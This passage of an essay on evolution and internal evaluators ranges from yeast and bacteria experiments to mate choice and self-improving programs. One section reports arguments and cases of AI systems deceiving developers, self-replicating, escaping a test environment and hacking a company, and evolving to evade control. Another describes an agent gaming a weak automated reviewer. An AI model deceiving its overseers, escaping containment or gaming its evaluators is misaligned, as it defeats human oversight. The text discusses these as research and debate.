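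The experiment has since passed 1,500 days and 7,500 generations, according to Bozdag. Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) found that yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two had appeared within the first 50 days and persisted for the next 950. Doubled genomes are usually unstable, but selection for size evidently preserved them in this experiment. Diffusion cannot bring enough food to the inner cells of large clusters. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that the yeast's metabolism makes the surrounding liquid flow, which lets large clusters keep growing exponentially.

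The researchers in this experiment judged the clusters by size. They wanted larger clusters and demanded ever faster settling, much as a breeder raises a standard. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that the settling test does not copy any particular natural condition. But nobody judged the clusters on cell shape, entanglement or chromosome number. In Georgia Tech's *Scientists uncover key mechanism in evolution*, Ratcliff calls the discovery of genome doubling's role "completely serendipitous".

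Clusters can also spread without selection for size. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* describes yeast that lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps control cell division. The multicellular snowflake form outcompeted single cells in cultures that the researchers simply diluted every two days. Multicellularity may have spread there as a by-product of changes in cell division.

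New groups attract cheats, too. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes cheating in a related yeast, where single cells attach to snowflake clusters and sink with them. These cells pass the settling test without building a cluster, and they multiply faster than the cells that build one.

### Bacteria that use cheats as seeds

An earlier experiment used *Pseudomonas*, the bacterium that evolved the fast-mutating repeat, to study the origin of multicellular life. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) treated the mat these bacteria form as a simple body. They counted cells that make no cellulose as cheats, because these cells share the mat's access to oxygen without helping to hold it together. Cheats eventually make the mat collapse, but they can also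 found a new one if a mutation restores their cellulose production, so the researchers used them as the mat's seeds.

A line died if it failed to switch between mats and cheats on schedule, or if its mat collapsed early. The later experiment reused this schedule. A first trial did not replace dead lines, and all 120 lines had died by the sixth cycle, mostly because too few cheats appeared in time. The main experiment divided the lines into 15 groups of eight and replaced dead lines with random survivors from the same group. About five of the eight lines died in each cycle, but every group still had living lines after ten.

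The evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, although each mat contained fewer cells. In the most successful line, a mutation in a DNA-repair gene made copying errors more common in a run of seven Gs in another gene, *wspR*. Gaining or losing a G switched cellulose production off or on. When the researchers reversed the repair mutation, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. In a control, mat-forming cells, never cheats, founded each new mat. No comparable life cycle evolved there, so the cheats were important to its evolution.

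Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lines had become "decoupled" from the fitness of cells. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), including Hammerschmidt and Rainey, later rejected this description in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They point out that the experiment measured the success of mats over a whole cycle but counted cells only within a single mat. Suppose an ancestral mat has 1 billion cells and leaves one new mat per cycle, while an evolved mat has 600 million cells and leaves 1.5. After five cycles, the ancestral line still has 1 billion cells, but the evolved line has 7.6 mats with about 4.6 billion cells, so the evolved cells have also left more descendants over the same period.

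Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for a broken trade-off, where a group escapes a compromise that limited its ancestors. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues may have seen one in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025). They took the most successful line through ten more cycles, with its switch either working or disabled, in tubes of the original width and in tubes about twice as wide. Mats collapsed much more often in the wide tubes, 40 times out of 96 in the first cycle compared with 3 out of 96 in the original width. Lines with a working switch died less often in tubes of both widths.

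In the wide tubes, all the final survivors among the lines without the switch descended from a single tube in the second cycle. A new switch that depended on a different repair gene evolved there. In two of the other treatments, lines that became better at surviving one phase of the cycle became worse at surviving the other, but these lines showed no such trade-off.

The researchers imposed the life cycle and decided which lines had failed, as they did in the later experiment with the repeat. Doulcier and colleagues describe how the same process could happen in a pond without anyone judging the mats. Mats would grow around separate reeds, some would sink, and cells from the surviving mats would colonize the empty reeds. The mats would compete by lasting and spreading. The pond is still a thought experiment, but it shows that the surroundings could provide the conditions for selection among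 groups before groups have evolved any way of reproducing.

### Did evolution become faster?

The dates of the major transitions are weak evidence that evolution has sped up. More than two billion years passed between the genetic code and the oldest known eukaryotes, but less than 600 million between early animals and language. Colonies could not come before animals, nor language before brains, so the later transitions had to be recent. People also compiled the list, and they may notice more of the important steps near their own place in history.

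Some transitions probably slowed adaptation in calendar time. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, whereas an elephant generation takes about 25 years. Large organisms also tend to have smaller populations, which produce fewer new mutations and lose a larger share of the useful ones to drift.

There is a stronger case that sex made evolution faster. Hledík and colleagues' limit on the information a population can gain per generation is twice as high for sexual organisms as for asexual ones, all else being equal. In 2016, Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai compared sexual and asexual yeast populations over about 1,000 generations. Those that mated periodically adapted faster because recombination separated beneficial mutations from harmful ones in the same cell.

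Multicellularity mainly gave selection new traits to act on. In yeast, the *ACE2* mutation added one such trait, cluster size. Single cells have no cluster size, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 20,000-fold increase. Once cells formed clusters, a mutation that lengthened the cells also changed the shape of the whole cluster, and new clusters inherited the change.

Researchers could separate speed from range by giving single-celled and clustered yeast the same new challenge, such as a drug, and measuring how fast each adapts per generation and per day. Biologists can also compare the many lineages that evolved multicellularity independently with their closest single-celled relatives. They can't make such a comparison for the eukaryotic cell, because all known eukaryotes share a single origin.

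*Evolutionary Connectionism* asks whether evolution systematically improves its own workings. The transitions alone cannot establish that it does. Selection for immediate benefits sometimes produced new forms of inheritance and new individuals with much greater possibilities, but it also produced tapeworms and contagious tumors.

### Could evolving AI be the next transition?

Szathmáry now argues that another transition may be close. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose components and learning rules could evolve. In their "breeder" scenario, people choose which systems to copy. In their "ecosystem" scenario, systems spread according to how well they survive and reproduce in an open environment. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites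 evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves. Tierra had no judge of value comparable to a breeder, although its programmer built the world and its rules.

Müller and colleagues fear that the breeder scenario could turn into the ecosystem one. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as meat or fur, which had little effect on their control over the animals. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the researchers' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that when control is imperfect, selection most strongly favors the ability to evade it.

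The arithmetic is the same as for antibiotic resistance. Suppose a cleanup program deletes 99.9% of ordinary self-copying agents but only 99% of a rare resistant type, and the survivors then multiply until the population is back to its former size. The ratio of resistant to ordinary agents rises tenfold with each cleanup. If the resistant type starts as one in a million, it makes up half the population after six rounds. This happens only if the agents can copy themselves freely and pass on their resistance.

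The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that present AI systems do not evolve this way. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls today's AI domesticated, because people set the tests and decide which systems to keep. Even agents that rewrite their own code are selected by their scores on benchmarks that people chose. He also notes that chess programs have become vastly stronger without becoming harder to control.

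Chess programs are a poor test because they choose only chess moves, whereas an agent with access to a computer might be able to copy itself. Boudry's point about breeding is stronger. Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few decades many were friendly toward people. Breeders can select directly for controllability if they can measure it.

The two sides disagree about whether having many breeders matters. When anyone can download and modify a model, one user may favor helpfulness, another engagement and another the ability to evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this resembles an ecosystem. Boudry compares it to the thousands of owners who shaped dogs and crops, which Darwin would have called unconscious selection. Each user judges only their own system and nobody judges where the whole population is heading, so the result could be something none of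 them wanted, even though the selection was not blind.

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding by humans can fail because people can judge complex systems only by their behavior. Behavioral tests easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do it. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could let the ecosystem scenario begin, and that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty.

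Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged dogs by appearance and behavior without understanding their genes. He adds that a model gains nothing from deceiving people unless deception makes models like it more common. At present, he argues, developers retrain models that appear deceptive, which selects against the trait. But this works only on deception they notice. If they keep the models that pass their tests, they may also favor those whose deception goes undetected, so even with a judge, selection may not produce what the judge wants.

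A comment under Boudry's essay raises a 2026 case in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case weakens any assurance that developers can contain their systems, but an escape is evolution only if the agents also leave copies with heritable differences that affect survival.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for this directly by asking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in them, what makes them vary, what selects among them, and what access they have to the outside world. This is more useful than arguing over whether a system is "domesticated", since people could control some of these steps and not others. Boudry and his opponents agree on at least one precaution, a ban on releasing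 self-replicating agents.

Even uncontrolled evolution of AI would not necessarily be a major transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that greater complexity and teams of cooperating agents also appear in ordinary evolution, but suggests that a new kind of individual made of humans and machines would qualify.

### Could humans and AI become one individual?

According to Rainey, a human-AI pair would count as a single evolutionary individual only if such pairs varied, produced new pairs that resembled them, and differed in how many new pairs they produced because of traits of the pair. A person who depends on an AI assistant does not meet these conditions, however close the partnership.

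Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple social rule could meet the condition of inheritance. Children inherit their parents' genes, so if each child also received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, a human-AI pair that worked well together could pass on both halves. In his 2026 paper, Rainey compares this with two other possibilities. In one, AI lineages could reproduce by themselves and then become tied to humans, as the ancestors of mitochondria became tied to their hosts. In the other, large AI systems could influence which people have children without reproducing themselves. This second possibility would change human evolution but would not create a new individual, because human-AI pairs would not have descendants as pairs.

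The inherited-device route is slow because human generations are long. At 26 years per generation, the 96-generation takeover in the first section's worked example would take about 2,500 years. The devices would have to keep passing on the relevant differences for much of that time, but companies now replace their models within months. Rainey also considers businesses, which could reproduce much faster. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, people could copy the system to start a new company that resembled the old one. Competition could then favor the combinations of people and AI that spread most reliably.

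None of this requires anyone to judge the new individual. A law could assign devices to children without anyone rating them, and human-AI pairs that had more children would become more common. Parents might choose which algorithms to pass on, and customers might choose between companies, but they would be judging an assistant or a product, not the human-AI individual that their choices helped to spread.

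Selection would not protect the human half of a human-AI combination just because it came first. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. In it, Rainey's coauthor Michael Hochberg says this change would not necessarily be threatening, since many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more stable organization. In a later paper, however, Rainey warns that humans could end up like the bacteria that became mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus.

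## Can selection produce judges, and what happens once they take part?

Organisms evaluate many things, even though natural selection itself involves no evaluator. Bacteria swim toward some chemicals and away from others, and female birds turn down most of the males that court them. Selection seems to have produced these internal evaluators just as it produced eyes. Some biologists and philosophers object that selection works only on beings to which something already matters, so evaluation must have come first.

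### Relevance and staying alive

An organism's surroundings have no definite number of features, and before it can solve a problem it has to pick out the few that matter to the problem. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call this relevance realization in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. A program that searched for the useful features would first need a list of features and a measure of usefulness. Choosing those is another problem of relevance, which needs a search of its own. They conclude that no algorithm can do the whole job, because a programmer always has to supply the starting list.

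In their view, organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own. A living cell makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it going, and each part depends on others to exist. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad, even though it is aware of neither. In their words, "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". A program has nothing to lose, so nothing is relevant to it. They also hold that evolution by natural selection requires this self-maintaining organization. If so, selection could not have created the first beings for which things could be good or bad.

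### Functions that come from history

The main alternative derives standards from the past. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Holding up glasses isn't a function of noses, because it doesn't explain why people have them. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this idea to natural selection in the selected-effects account, which holds that a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favor it in the organism's ancestors. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) rejects the account but describes it as the most widely accepted of its kind.

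The account explains how a part can malfunction. A heart with a hole in its inner wall may pump too little blood to keep a person alive, but pumping is still its function, because pumping is why hearts spread. The philosopher Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function by what it contributes to the abilities of the whole system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), Cummins accepted that such a heart would lack that function.

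Jaeger and colleagues' view resembles a third, "organizational" account, on which the heart's function is to pump because pumping maintains the body, which in turn maintains the heart. This account has the advantage that a new beneficial mutation can have a function as soon as it helps its first carrier. On the selected-effects account, the mutation has no function until selection has acted on it.

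Self-sacrifice is harder for the organizational account to explain. Pacific salmon stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds and die soon after they breed. If the right thing for a salmon to do is whatever keeps it alive, this behavior is a mistake. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes white blood cells that chase bacteria much as an amoeba chases its prey, but to protect the body rather than to feed themselves.

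Defenders can reply that the system being maintained is the whole body in one case and the line of parents and offspring in the other. But Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that an organizational account that spans generations has the same structure as Wright's. The salmon example supports their argument, since salmon breed this way because earlier salmon that did so left descendants.

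### A molecule and a bacterium

Selection can act on things that do nothing to maintain themselves. In 1967, Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. They shortened the wait between transfers, which favored RNA that the enzyme copied quickly. By the 74th transfer, the RNA was 83% shorter and the enzyme copied it much faster. The RNA met all the conditions for natural selection, although an RNA molecule cannot feed or repair itself. In *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, Bedau (1991) imagined crystals evolving in a similar way on a lifeless world.

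So selection does not require beings that have something at stake. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the enzyme came from living cells and that the RNA only became simpler. They are mainly interested in open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new ways of life, and Spiegelman's experiment does not show that molecules alone can do that.

The RNA is also a problem for the selected-effects account. On that account, binding the enzyme is the RNA's function because selection favored it, and a mutant that cannot bind is defective. Bedau thought it absurd that anything in a lifeless world could have a function. Even if the RNA does have a function, it contains no evaluator, because nothing in it responds to one option as better than another.

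The bacterium *E. coli* contains a judge. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Receptor proteins bind certain sugars and amino acids, and the cell's chemistry compares the amount bound now with the amount bound a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs toward the source last longer.

In 1969, Julius Adler showed that the bacteria respond to the chemicals themselves, not to the nourishment they provide. Mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam toward it, and some chemicals that the bacteria could use as food did not attract them. Unlike a river that drowns wolves, a bacterium can therefore make a mistake in judging food.

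Both accounts can explain why swimming toward a useless chemical is a mistake. On one, the cell wastes energy it needs to maintain itself; on the other, its receptors spread because they led its ancestors to food. But only the history of selection explains why the cell responds to galactose in particular. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the bacterium's ability to tell good from bad to trial and error over countless generations, and so concede much of the selected-effects case.

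This history also offers a way out of the regress. The bacterium inherits five kinds of receptor, so it doesn't have to search an endless list of features for the relevant ones. Lineages with less useful receptors left fewer descendants, so nobody had to specify the relevant features in advance. A population of programs whose sensors varied, and whose survival depended on the results, could escape the regress in the same way. The argument therefore shows that reasoning alone cannot get started, but not that only living things can find what is relevant.

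### Why selection builds evaluators

An animal dies only once, and its death does not show which of its thousands of choices was the bad one. Pain and appetite provide feedback many times a day, while the animal can still act on it. In 2006, James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described families in northern Pakistan in which some people felt no pain because of a mutation in one gene. One boy performed in the street by walking on hot coals and putting knives through his arms. He died before he turned 14, after jumping off a roof.

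Feedback during life can also speed up evolution. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in a 1987 simulation in which each organism had 20 switches and only one combination of settings was useful. An organism with 20 randomly fixed switches has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right, and being nearly right is no help. Hinton and Nowlan left about half the switches open and fixed a quarter correctly and a quarter wrongly. Each organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, stopping if it found the right combination.

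An organism could succeed only if none of its switches was fixed wrongly. In the first generation, the chance of this was (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%, which is about three organisms in a population of 1,000. Organisms that found the right combination sooner left more offspring, so correctly fixed switches became common within a few dozen generations. The organisms did not pass on what they had learned. They had to recognize the right combination when they reached it, and Hinton and Nowlan built in this ability, an internal evaluator, without explaining how it could evolve.

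Selection also shapes what animals can learn easily. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavored water while lights flashed and a device clicked. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavor but not the lights and clicks, and the shocked rats did the reverse. In the wild, food is more likely than flashing lights to cause illness. The rats had apparently inherited a rough guide to which events are related, so they didn't have to test every possible connection.

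None of these evaluators measures reproduction. An animal's number of grandchildren is settled too late to help it choose its next meal, so selection has favored responses to cues that used to predict reproductive success or failure, such as sweetness or tissue damage. These cues can stop being reliable when the environment changes.

Mayflies are a well-documented case. The adults live for about a day and have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarized light it reflects. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that swarms near a Hungarian stream were laying eggs on a dry asphalt road, where the eggs died. Asphalt can polarize light more strongly than water does, so by the mayflies' standard the road was better than the stream. Selection can still correct this standard, because mayflies that lay on roads leave no descendants, but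 the correction takes many generations and suitable mutations.

### How choosing mates can run away

An evaluator in one animal can also determine whether another animal reproduces. Ronald Fisher proposed in 1915, and more fully in 1930, that this could exaggerate a trait far beyond the point where it was useful. Suppose males with slightly longer tails once flew better, so females who preferred them had healthier sons. As the preference spreads, long-tailed males gain a second advantage because they attract more mates. Tails can then keep getting longer even after the added length makes flying harder.

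The preference can also keep strengthening because of how the genes are inherited. Females with a strong preference tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring often inherit genes for both the preference and the tail, and the two become genetically correlated. Sons carry the preference genes without using them, and when long-tailed sons father more young, they spread those genes too. The preference therefore spreads with the tails it favors, much as a mutator gene spreads by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation.

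Mark Kirkpatrick analyzed a simple version in 1982, with two kinds of male and two kinds of female. As an illustration, suppose that a long tail lowers a male's chance of surviving to breed by 20%. Some females mate at random, while a share *p* are three times as likely to accept a long-tailed male as a short-tailed one. When long tails are rare, a long-tailed male does as well as other males if

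0.8 × (1 + 2*p*) = 1,

which gives *p* = 12.5%. If fewer females than that are choosy, long tails disappear. If more than 30% are, long tails spread to every male, despite the deaths they cause. In between, the two kinds of male coexist. With 20% choosy females, for example, about 43% of males are born with the genes for long tails.

At each of these balances, long-tailed and short-tailed males have the same number of young on average, so the preference neither spreads nor declines. Nothing in the model makes one balance better than another, and drift can move the population between them. Two populations of the same species could therefore end up with different preferences by chance alone.

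In 1981, Russell Lande had shown when the process runs away. He let tail length and preference vary continuously. Suppose that preference gives a male *g*% more offspring for each extra centimeter of tail than the tail costs him in survival. Tails then grow. Each centimeter of growth strengthens the preference by *b* percentage points, through the genetic correlation, and raises the survival cost of a further centimeter by *c* points. After tails have grown by *x* centimeters, the remaining advantage of a further centimeter is

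*g* + (*b* − *c*)*x*.

If *g* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the advantage reaches zero after two centimeters of growth, and tails stop growing. If *b* = 1.2 instead, the advantage rises to 1.4 after two centimeters and 3 after ten, so tails grow faster and faster.

Real tails can't keep getting longer forever. A bird that can barely fly gets caught or starves, so the harm to survival eventually grows faster than the preference. The population may also run out of genetic variation for longer tails. In addition, a female who inspects many males loses time and risks meeting a predator. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 that even a small disadvantage of this kind makes the preference decline unless something offsets it. In their model, a preference can last if mutations shorten tails more often than they lengthen them, because choosy females then keep having more attractive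 sons than other females do.

Experiments have confirmed that preferences and traits can evolve together. Males of some fly species have eyes on the ends of long stalks. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred such flies for 13 generations, choosing the males with the longest stalks in some lines and the shortest in others. They did not select females for their preferences, but when they tested the females in 1994, those from the short-stalk lines preferred short-stalked males, while other females preferred long-stalked ones.

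This is good evidence for the genetic correlation, but it does not show that a runaway produced the stalks. Perhaps only healthy males can grow long stalks, in which case females who prefer them also get healthier offspring. The preference would then be a proxy for health that survival keeps roughly accurate. In Fisher's process, the preference has no link to health, and a male is a good mate mainly because other females will find his sons attractive.

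A choosy female is a judge of value, because her nervous system scores males by a standard. But the males she accepts help pass on that standard, so runaway sexual selection is close to a closed loop. The loop does not control whether a male with a long tail can still find food and escape predators.

### When each side is the other's test

Parasites also affect which hosts leave offspring, and hosts affect which parasites do, usually without choosing as a female bird does. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared such evolution to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

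In 2011, Levi Morran and colleagues compared a fixed opponent with an evolving one. They used the worm *C. elegans*, which can fertilize itself or mate with a male, and a bacterium that kills it. In some populations, every generation of worms faced the same stored strain of bacteria. In others, the researchers infected each new generation with bacteria from worms that had just died, so the bacteria could evolve.

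Mating at first became much more common both in worms exposed to a fixed strain of bacteria and in worms whose bacteria could evolve. It stayed common in the worms with evolving bacteria but later fell back to about its original level in the others, presumably because they had adapted to the fixed strain and no longer needed new combinations of genes. Worms that could only fertilize themselves died out within 20 generations when their bacteria could evolve.

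An evolving opponent can thus keep exerting pressure after a fixed one would have stopped, but this doesn't always produce lasting progress. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and their parasites from different layers of mud in a Belgian pond, and reported in 2007 that parasites infected hosts from their own layer better than hosts from earlier or later ones. The parasites had kept up with their current hosts without getting better at infecting water fleas in general. A defense that has stopped working can work again once the parasites have lost the ability to overcome it.

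Programmers can prevent such circling by keeping old opponents. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* describes an experiment with Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote new programs to defeat a growing set of earlier ones. The new programs' strategies became more general, and programs with different code came to behave in similar ways. Parasites in a pond, by contrast, face only the hosts alive at the time.

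### Organisms that change what selects them

In niche construction, organisms change the conditions that select them or their descendants. Beavers do this by building dams, and humans did it by keeping cattle. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but different mutations that preserve it have spread in several herding populations in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. These mutations would have been of little use to people who drank no milk as adults, so herding and an appetite for milk changed which mutations selection favored.

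But the herders did not control how this worked. In 2022, Richard Evershed, Mark Thomas and colleagues reported that Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the mutation became common. How much milk people used did not explain when the mutation spread. Evershed's team suggested that famine and disease caused much of the selection, since diarrhea from undigested milk sugar is usually a nuisance but can kill a starving or sick person.

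John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argue that niche construction should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection. Richard Dawkins objects to treating every effect that organisms have on their surroundings as construction. Genes that make beavers build better dams can spread because the builders and their young benefit. But a change that affects every animal in the area equally gives no advantage to the genes that caused it, even if it later alters what selection favors. Niche construction can therefore improve or worsen conditions for the builders.

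Such feedback complicates the selected-effects account of function. A trait may help its carriers while it is rare and harm them once it is common, or it may change the surroundings that made it useful. Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that these cases are too widespread to treat as exceptions. Samir Okasha replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the problem is less serious if populations usually settle into a stable balance. Runaway preferences are a hard case for this reply, because Lande's model has no stable balance when the genetic correlation is strong enough.

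### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Computer scientists have built a system in which evaluators evolve together with the agents they judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edit their own code and keep versions that do well on a fixed test. The new system grows a family tree of workspaces, each containing an agent that does a task, such as writing scientific papers, and one that evaluates the results. Another agent edits a workspace to produce a new one. The edits change the agents' instructions and code, but not the language models that run them.

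One evaluator judges all the agents' work during each stage of the search and stays fixed until the next checkpoint. Meanwhile, edits produce alternative evaluators. At the checkpoint, the system compares them with the current evaluator on an "anchor", a fixed set of trusted examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, these are 100 papers, half accepted and half rejected. For proofs, they are solutions to Olympiad problems that people have graded.

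The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, set so that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being higher. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right has an estimate of 0.53, while one that gets 75 of 100 right has an estimate of 0.67. The second would win, although its raw accuracy is lower. In a tie, the current evaluator stays. If a rival wins, the system deletes every score the old evaluator gave, because the two may have judged by different standards. Checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on, which limits the work of rescoring old agents.

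Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a similar search whose evaluator never changed.

| Test | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Average proof score, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE result is weaker evidence for evolving evaluators than it looks. The test had only 28 tasks, and the difference was 23 solved against 21. The search also found its best programmer before it had a good code reviewer. Every reviewer up to that point had approved at least four in five of the failing programs it saw, so the reviewers could hardly have guided the search toward correct programs. The gain may have come from edits that helped both roles, since 83% of the accepted code changes either affected code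 that the programmer and reviewer shared or changed both roles.

The best proof writer took about four times as much searching to find as the one in the fixed-evaluator column. One of the three automated graders had also evolved alongside it. Without that grader, the proof writer's average score falls to 4.03, still above the fixed-evaluator search's 3.60 but slightly below the 4.08 of a system people designed for such proofs.

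The paper-writing results are better evidence that replacing evaluators matters. In a separate test with a smaller model, a writer that faced the same reviewer throughout eventually had all 75 of its papers accepted. That reviewer judged only 78% of the trusted examples correctly, compared with 95% for the reviewer that evolved under the full system. The writer had apparently learned to satisfy a mediocre reviewer, and once every paper passed, the reviewer could no longer be used to tell better writers from worse ones.

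Automated reviewers also favored machine-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human papers. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the machine-written ones. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

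Equal acceptance rates don't show that the new reviewer judged the papers fairly. Nobody had checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection, and no human reviewer read any of the generated papers. If the generated papers were worse than the human-written ones, a fair reviewer would have accepted fewer of them.

### The anchor and the long tail

On their laboratory's website, Iacob and colleagues compare the anchor to a floor that stops the evaluators from drifting. Predators and hunger have a similar effect in Fisher's process, but they act directly on the males and only indirectly on the females' standard. They kill a male whose tail is too long, however attractive he is. In paper writing, the anchor tests only the reviewers, so a paper with a false result passes if it fools them. The programming system also runs the programs, so it tests both the programs and their evaluators.

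Anchoring reviewers to trusted examples removes one weakness of mate choice. In Kirkpatrick's model, many different preferences can persist equally well, so chance can move a population from one to another. When trusted examples alone decide whether to replace a reviewer, the Red Queen Gödel Machine does so only if another reviewer does better on the same examples. But the examples also limit how far reviewers can improve. If the comparison is exact, each new reviewer has to get at least one more example right than the last, so 100 examples allow at most 100 replacements.

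The anchor contains only old examples, so a new kind of paper may fool a reviewer in ways that none of them reveals. Survival costs do not have this limit, because they apply even to tails longer than any that existed before. But a female cannot learn from survival which healthy male is best, whereas the anchor records what people thought of each paper or proof. The anchor therefore supplies a judgment of value as well as independent correction, and any bias in the original decisions becomes part of the standard.

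Iacob and colleagues want to go beyond the anchor by adding further goals, as they did with the machine-written papers. In that case, the trusted examples still counted for three quarters of a reviewer's score, and the researchers chose to base the rest on rejecting the collected papers. If the system could choose its own goals and their weights, it could reduce the anchor's share until a reviewer that agreed with the writers scored higher than a more accurate one. A peacock cannot reduce the effect of predators on selection in this way, even if peahens strongly prefer his tail.

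## What changes when one system both selects and rewrites how it varies?

A gene can change how its carriers' offspring vary, but it cannot change what counts as surviving. A bacterium with a broken DNA repair gene may mutate a hundred times faster than normal, but its offspring starve for the same reasons as any others. If the extra mutations do more harm than good, the broken gene disappears with its carriers. A self-improving program may lack this protection. If it can edit both the code that proposes changes and the code that decides which ones to keep, it can raise its score by changing either.

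### Programs that tune their own mutation

Some programs have long controlled how they vary without changing how they select. An evolution strategy searches for numbers that minimize some quantity, such as the error of a forecast. It adds random amounts to its best candidates so far and keeps the results that do better. The typical size of these amounts is called the step size. Large steps reach a distant solution faster than small ones, but they overshoot a nearby solution.

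Since the 1970s, programmers have let evolution strategies adjust their own step sizes, with each candidate carrying its own. To make a new candidate, the program multiplies the step size by a random factor and then uses the result to change the other numbers. Candidates with unsuitable step sizes seldom turn out well, so selection adjusts the step size "for free", as *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) puts it. Mutators spread among bacteria in the same way, by being inherited along with the beneficial mutations they produce.

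Mutation can also shrink to nothing. Suppose that of twenty offspring made with large steps, nineteen are 2 points worse than their parent and one is 10 points better. The average change is −1.4 points. Offspring made without any mutation change by 0, so they do better on average, and candidates that hardly mutate can take over even when only large steps lead to further improvement. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed judging each mutation rate by the best offspring it produces. In the example, this favors large steps, because their best offspring gains 10 points and offspring made without mutation gain none. The method beat ordinary self-adjustment and several other methods in almost all the paper's tests. Self-adjustment did well only on fairly smooth problems, where small steps keep leading to small improvements.

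A step size can also shrink because of failures it didn't cause. Hamano, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization*, studied a strategy that enlarges its steps after a success and shrinks them after a failure, on problems where some of the numbers must be whole. Programmers set a minimum rate of change for the whole numbers to keep them from getting stuck too soon. Suppose there are many whole numbers, all already right, and on average one changes in each offspring. All of them then stay right in only about 37% of offspring. Even tiny steps improve the remaining numbers at most half the time, so at most about 18% of offspring succeed. Under a common rule that shrinks the steps whenever fewer than 20% succeed, the steps keep shrinking however far away the solution is. Hamano and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the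 whole-number changes, together with a suitable success threshold, restores steady progress.

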